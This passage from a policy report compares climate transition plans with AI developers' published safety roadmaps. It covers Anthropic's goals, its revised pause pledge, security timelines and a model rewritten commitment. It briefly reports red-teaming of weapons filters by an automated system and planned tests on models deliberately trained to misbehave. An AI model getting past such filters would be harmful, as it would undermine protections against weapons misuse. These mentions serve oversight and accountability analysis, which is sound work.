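Signposts with triggers work better at this speed than fixed dates. Larkmoor could set its trigger at the model capability where it needs to start building. To have nine months left before the model's horizon reaches 40 hours, it must start at about 16 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, at 8 hours if it doubles every four months, and at 5 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Its model is already at 12 hours, so the company has missed the trigger in both of the faster cases. If it had published the 8-hour trigger a year earlier, outsiders could have asked why work had not begun.

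Short timescales also make forecasts easier to check. Most of the managers who wrote a climate scenario for 2050 will have retired before anyone can check it, but readers can compare Larkmoor's forecast with the result in six months. Developers should publish this comparison for every forecast. A company that has guessed too low three times in a row needs a larger safety margin, and readers will know to distrust its next forecast.

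Secrecy is the hardest problem to resolve. If Larkmoor announces that its protection against theft will be two months late, it tells thieves when to try. Revealing how close it is to a powerful model may also encourage rivals to hurry. These dangers are more serious than the risk of exposing commercial secrets, which makes companies vague in their climate reports.

Larkmoor could give the regulator a confidential annex with the dangerous details, including the dates, the weak points and the full calculation. Signatories of the Code already give the regulator their unredacted frameworks. The public version would still contain the growth rates tested, the decision rule, and whether the plan passed. Publishing a failure could help an attacker a little, so Larkmoor might delay that result until it had closed the gap or paused the model.

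Outsiders would then have to trust that somebody competent reads the annex. The regulator could publicly confirm that the annex contains a calculation for every required growth rate, without revealing the results. Larkmoor could also publish the old annex once the new safeguards were working. By then its dates would no longer help a thief, but they would still show whether the company had foreseen the problem.

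## Can climate transition plans serve as a model for published AI safety plans?

A transition plan is a company's published account of how it will change its business to meet climate goals. The British government set up the Transition Plan Taskforce (TPT) in 2022 to define good practice for these plans. More than 100 organisations from finance, business, civil society, government and universities supported the work, according to the TPT's *Disclosure Framework* (2023).

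### What a transition plan contains

The Transition Plan Taskforce (TPT) organised its template around ambition, action and accountability. Mondaq's *Disclosure Framework on UK Transition Plans* (2023) explains that ambition covers a company's main aims, action covers its policies and the resources behind them, and accountability covers targets, interim targets and the board's role. The actions should span the short, medium and long term, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Transition Plan Taskforce publishes final disclosure framework* (2023). The outline in the taskforce's *The TPT Disclosure Framework* (2023) also has separate entries for financial planning, executive pay, staff skills, and the key assumptions and external factors the plan depends on.

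Unlike a target, a plan explains how the company will get there, as IAS Plus' *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance* (2023) points out. Saltmarsh Cement, for example, has a target of cutting kiln emissions per tonne of cement by 30% between 2025 and 2035. Its scenario analysis estimates what a carbon price of $80 would do to its profit. An investor can't learn from the target or the analysis which kiln Saltmarsh will change first, who will pay for it, or what happens if builders refuse the new cement.

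Interim targets let readers spot trouble early. Saltmarsh planned a 3% cut in the first year and achieved 1%. To meet its 2035 target, it now needs to cut about 3.2 percentage points a year for nine years. At its present pace, it would reach only 10% by 2035. If it had published only the 2035 target, it could have avoided disclosing the shortfall for most of a decade.

Rules on transition plans have mostly dealt with disclosure. IFRS S2 does not require a company to adopt a transition plan, but a company that has one must disclose it, including its key assumptions and dependencies. The IFRS Foundation published guidance on these disclosures in 2025, drawing on the Transition Plan Taskforce's work. In 2023, the British government committed to consult on making the largest companies disclose their plans "if they have them", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Transition Plan Taskforce*. A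 company can therefore comply with such rules without having a plan.

When the TPT published its template, CDP, the environmental data nonprofit, judged that only 1 in 200 (0.5%) of the companies reporting to it had a credible transition plan, according to an online commentary, *Transition Plan Taskforce Disclosure Framework*. The figure depends on how strictly CDP defined "credible", and a company can fail a strict test by leaving out one item. It is far lower than the 4% of companies that matched all eleven TCFD items for 2022, although the two counts cover different companies.

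### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes something close to a transition plan for AI safety. Since February 2026, its policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most with target dates, for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy work. Anthropic (2026) hopes the public deadlines will act as a "forcing function" that gets busy departments to work together. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full roadmap, while the public version leaves out some details that could help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

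In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic keeps its old goals online with their original wording. The table lists the goals it has closed, with two security projects shown separately.

| Goal | First due date | What happened, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March. In May, Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal. |
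| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two had started by 2 April. |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with likely costs | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved". |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved. |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Achieved by 8 July. |
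| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October. |
| Beat outside testers at getting past Anthropic's own weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026. |

Anthropic did best on the last goal, though it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would reach it. It already paid outsiders who found ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then built an automated system to do the same job and compared its results with theirs, using eight questions on each of three generations of filter. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders.

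A sceptic could question the grade because the original goal was to match the collective ability of all the participants, which is a higher standard than matching the best single attempt at each question. Anthropic judged that its system's findings, taken together, were also more substantial, but it has so far published only a summary and plans a fuller account.

Anthropic did less well on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It meant to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, using models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, but admits that it did less of this than intended. It also stopped routinely reviewing samples of training data, because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed. The log lists the whole goal as "retired". Stopping reviews that added nothing was sensible, but the shortfall in testing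 looks like a missed goal.

The October roadmap has no dated alignment goal, though Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment two months earlier. The company says it is considering which alignment goals work best.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to its internal systems, isn't due until 1 July 2027. A model that thieves might want to steal because it can do this research could therefore exist for several months before the company finishes the improvements.

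### The two kinds of plan side by side

| Element | What Saltmarsh could publish | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 30% less carbon dioxide per tonne of cement by 2035 | Much better preparation in four areas, with no overall measure |
| Actions | Sell a lower-carbon blend, then replace the older kiln | Specific projects, such as central records of AI development that AI searches for threats |
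| Resources | $15 million this year for blending equipment | No budgets or staff numbers in the archived goals |
| Assumptions and dependencies | Builders will accept the blend and pay about $22 more a tonne | Confidence levels for several goals, and some technical uncertainties |
| Interim targets | A 3% cut in the first year | A date for most goals, and phases for some projects |
| Accountability | The operations director answers for the plan and loses part of a bonus if it fails | One officer answers for the whole safety policy, and a public log records changes |

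Anthropic's confidence levels are a useful addition to the TPT's outline, which has no separate entry for confidence. Without one, an investor cannot easily tell whether a company thinks a new kiln is nearly certain to work or might well fail. Over several years, readers could check whether Anthropic meets the goals it called likely more often than it meets its other goals.

The lack of detail on resources is easier to fix. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap. Anthropic moved the date for its secure research environment because it wanted the same people to work on more urgent security improvements. That may well have been the right choice, but readers would have understood it better if they had known how many people were working on each project.

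Accountability is the weakest part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires its risk reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. It also commits Anthropic to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic therefore sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and the policy sets no penalty for missing them.

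GovAI hoped in March 2026 that other developers would publish roadmaps too. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents discussed in earlier chapters contain some of what a roadmap needs. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, which is easy to measure, and Google DeepMind recommends security levels for models with particular abilities. To turn either into a plan, the company would also have to state the remaining work, its cost and a date.

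### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Companies revise long plans, so a good format has to allow for revisions. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. According to GovAI, that version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from 2024, had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

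In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. It still commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It also moved protection against theft by the most capable states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Its existing safeguards stayed in place. The chief executive and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by TIME.

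Anthropic rolled back its safety pledge partly because of competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Pausing on that evidence might not have persuaded anyone else to stop.

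Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy also distorted Anthropic's work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. But he worries that it drew security staff towards a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's servers, and away from many duller repairs. According to GovAI, a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold also has a reason not to admit the crossing.

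Critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, and who made plans because of it.

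The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic may have been right to change the policy, but an exception in the small print does little good if staff describe the promise as firm. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic did at least change the policy before it had a model that would have forced a pause, whereas xAI removed its thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded one.

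Like Anthropic, the oil company BP has revised its plans and blamed conditions outside its control. In 2020, BP planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped the goal and planned to produce more instead, because the world was moving away from oil more slowly than BP had expected. BP had published a number, so anyone could see how far it had retreated, but people still disagree about what Anthropic's promise to pause meant.

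Smaller changes need watching too. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. This July, it changed the start of the 90-day period in which it promises to update Claude's public constitution. The period used to start when Anthropic changed the version it used internally. It now starts when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the change, which could be much later. Both changes have reasonable explanations, but they also make the promises easier to keep. Readers can judge them only because Anthropic published the old wording beside the new.

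### Rewriting a vague commitment

For July 2027, Anthropic will "aim to achieve a strong majority" of the items on a list of important security improvements. If the list had 40 items, a strong majority could be 26 or 36. Anthropic writes in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link, so a company could finish 39 of the 40 and still be vulnerable to theft.

Larkmoor AI could write the same commitment like this:

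> We have a list of 40 security improvements, and 12 of them protect the files that contain our models. By 30 June, we will finish all 12 and at least 24 of the other 28. An improvement counts as finished only when an outside firm has tried to get round it and failed. Our chief security officer is responsible for this goal and has $18 million and 25 engineers for it. We expect to finish six of the 12 by 31 December. Five of the 12 need equipment that our supplier has promised for February. If the equipment is more than a month late, we will move our best model to the secure machines we already have and offer it to fewer customers. If a model reaches a 40-hour horizon before June, all 12 are due that day. If any of the 12 is late, we will not train a larger model until that improvement is finished, and the chief security officer will lose that year's bonus. If we miss our target of 24 for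 the others, we will within 14 days publish the number outstanding and a new date. Only the board's safety committee can change this goal, and it must publish the old and new versions together.

The commitment now has an owner, a date, a measure, a dependency and a consequence. The date also becomes earlier if a dangerous model arrives early, which would deal with the gap in Anthropic's timetable.

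Karnofsky has a point about rigid promises. If every late item stopped the company's training, staff would be tempted to complete items superficially, and managers would keep difficult items off the list. Larkmoor therefore has two consequences for late items and reserves the severe one, stopping training, for the 12 that matter most. Managers could still leave a hard item out of the 12, so the outside firm should also see the full list and report whether anything important is missing.

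As with its capability forecasts, Larkmoor could keep the details of the 12 improvements out of the public version.

### What if the plan depends on rivals and unknown science?

A developer can object that no company could honestly promise this much, because it doesn't know what its rivals will release and nobody yet knows how to solve some of the technical problems. Anthropic cites RAND research that found that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

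Saltmarsh cannot control everything either. It needs builders to accept a new cement and the government to keep the carbon price. A good transition plan lists both conditions in advance, because any company can find an excuse afterwards. If Larkmoor has named its supplier as a dependency and the equipment arrives on time, it can't blame the supplier for its own delay.

This reply deals fairly well with scientific uncertainty, because a company can promise to run a test or make a decision by a certain date even when it cannot promise the result. Anthropic's project on a secure research environment began that way, with a list of components and costs. Anthropic's goal on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, commits it to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can meet the goal whatever its research finds.

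Competition complicates AI safety plans more than climate transition plans. Saltmarsh reduces carbon dioxide emissions by burning less fuel, unless its customers switch to a dirtier plant. But if Anthropic pauses and a less careful company releases a similar model a month later, the public may face the same danger with weaker safeguards. This is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what other companies do. Under Anthropic's policy, however, the company itself decides whether the conditions for a delay apply, and it acknowledges there that it will often lack the information to know.

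If a plan depends on what rivals do, it would be more useful if outsiders could check that condition. Larkmoor could say that it will hold back a model with a 40-hour horizon until its safeguards are ready, unless an independent tester finds that two other companies have already released models as capable. Larkmoor would then have to show that the exception applied. The rule would still let Larkmoor release sooner if its rivals had, but there could be no later dispute about what the rule was.

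Competition also excuses much less than developers sometimes suggest. A rival's release might justify abandoning a pause, but a company can still name the person responsible for its security work, publish the budget for that work, and admit when it has missed a deadline.
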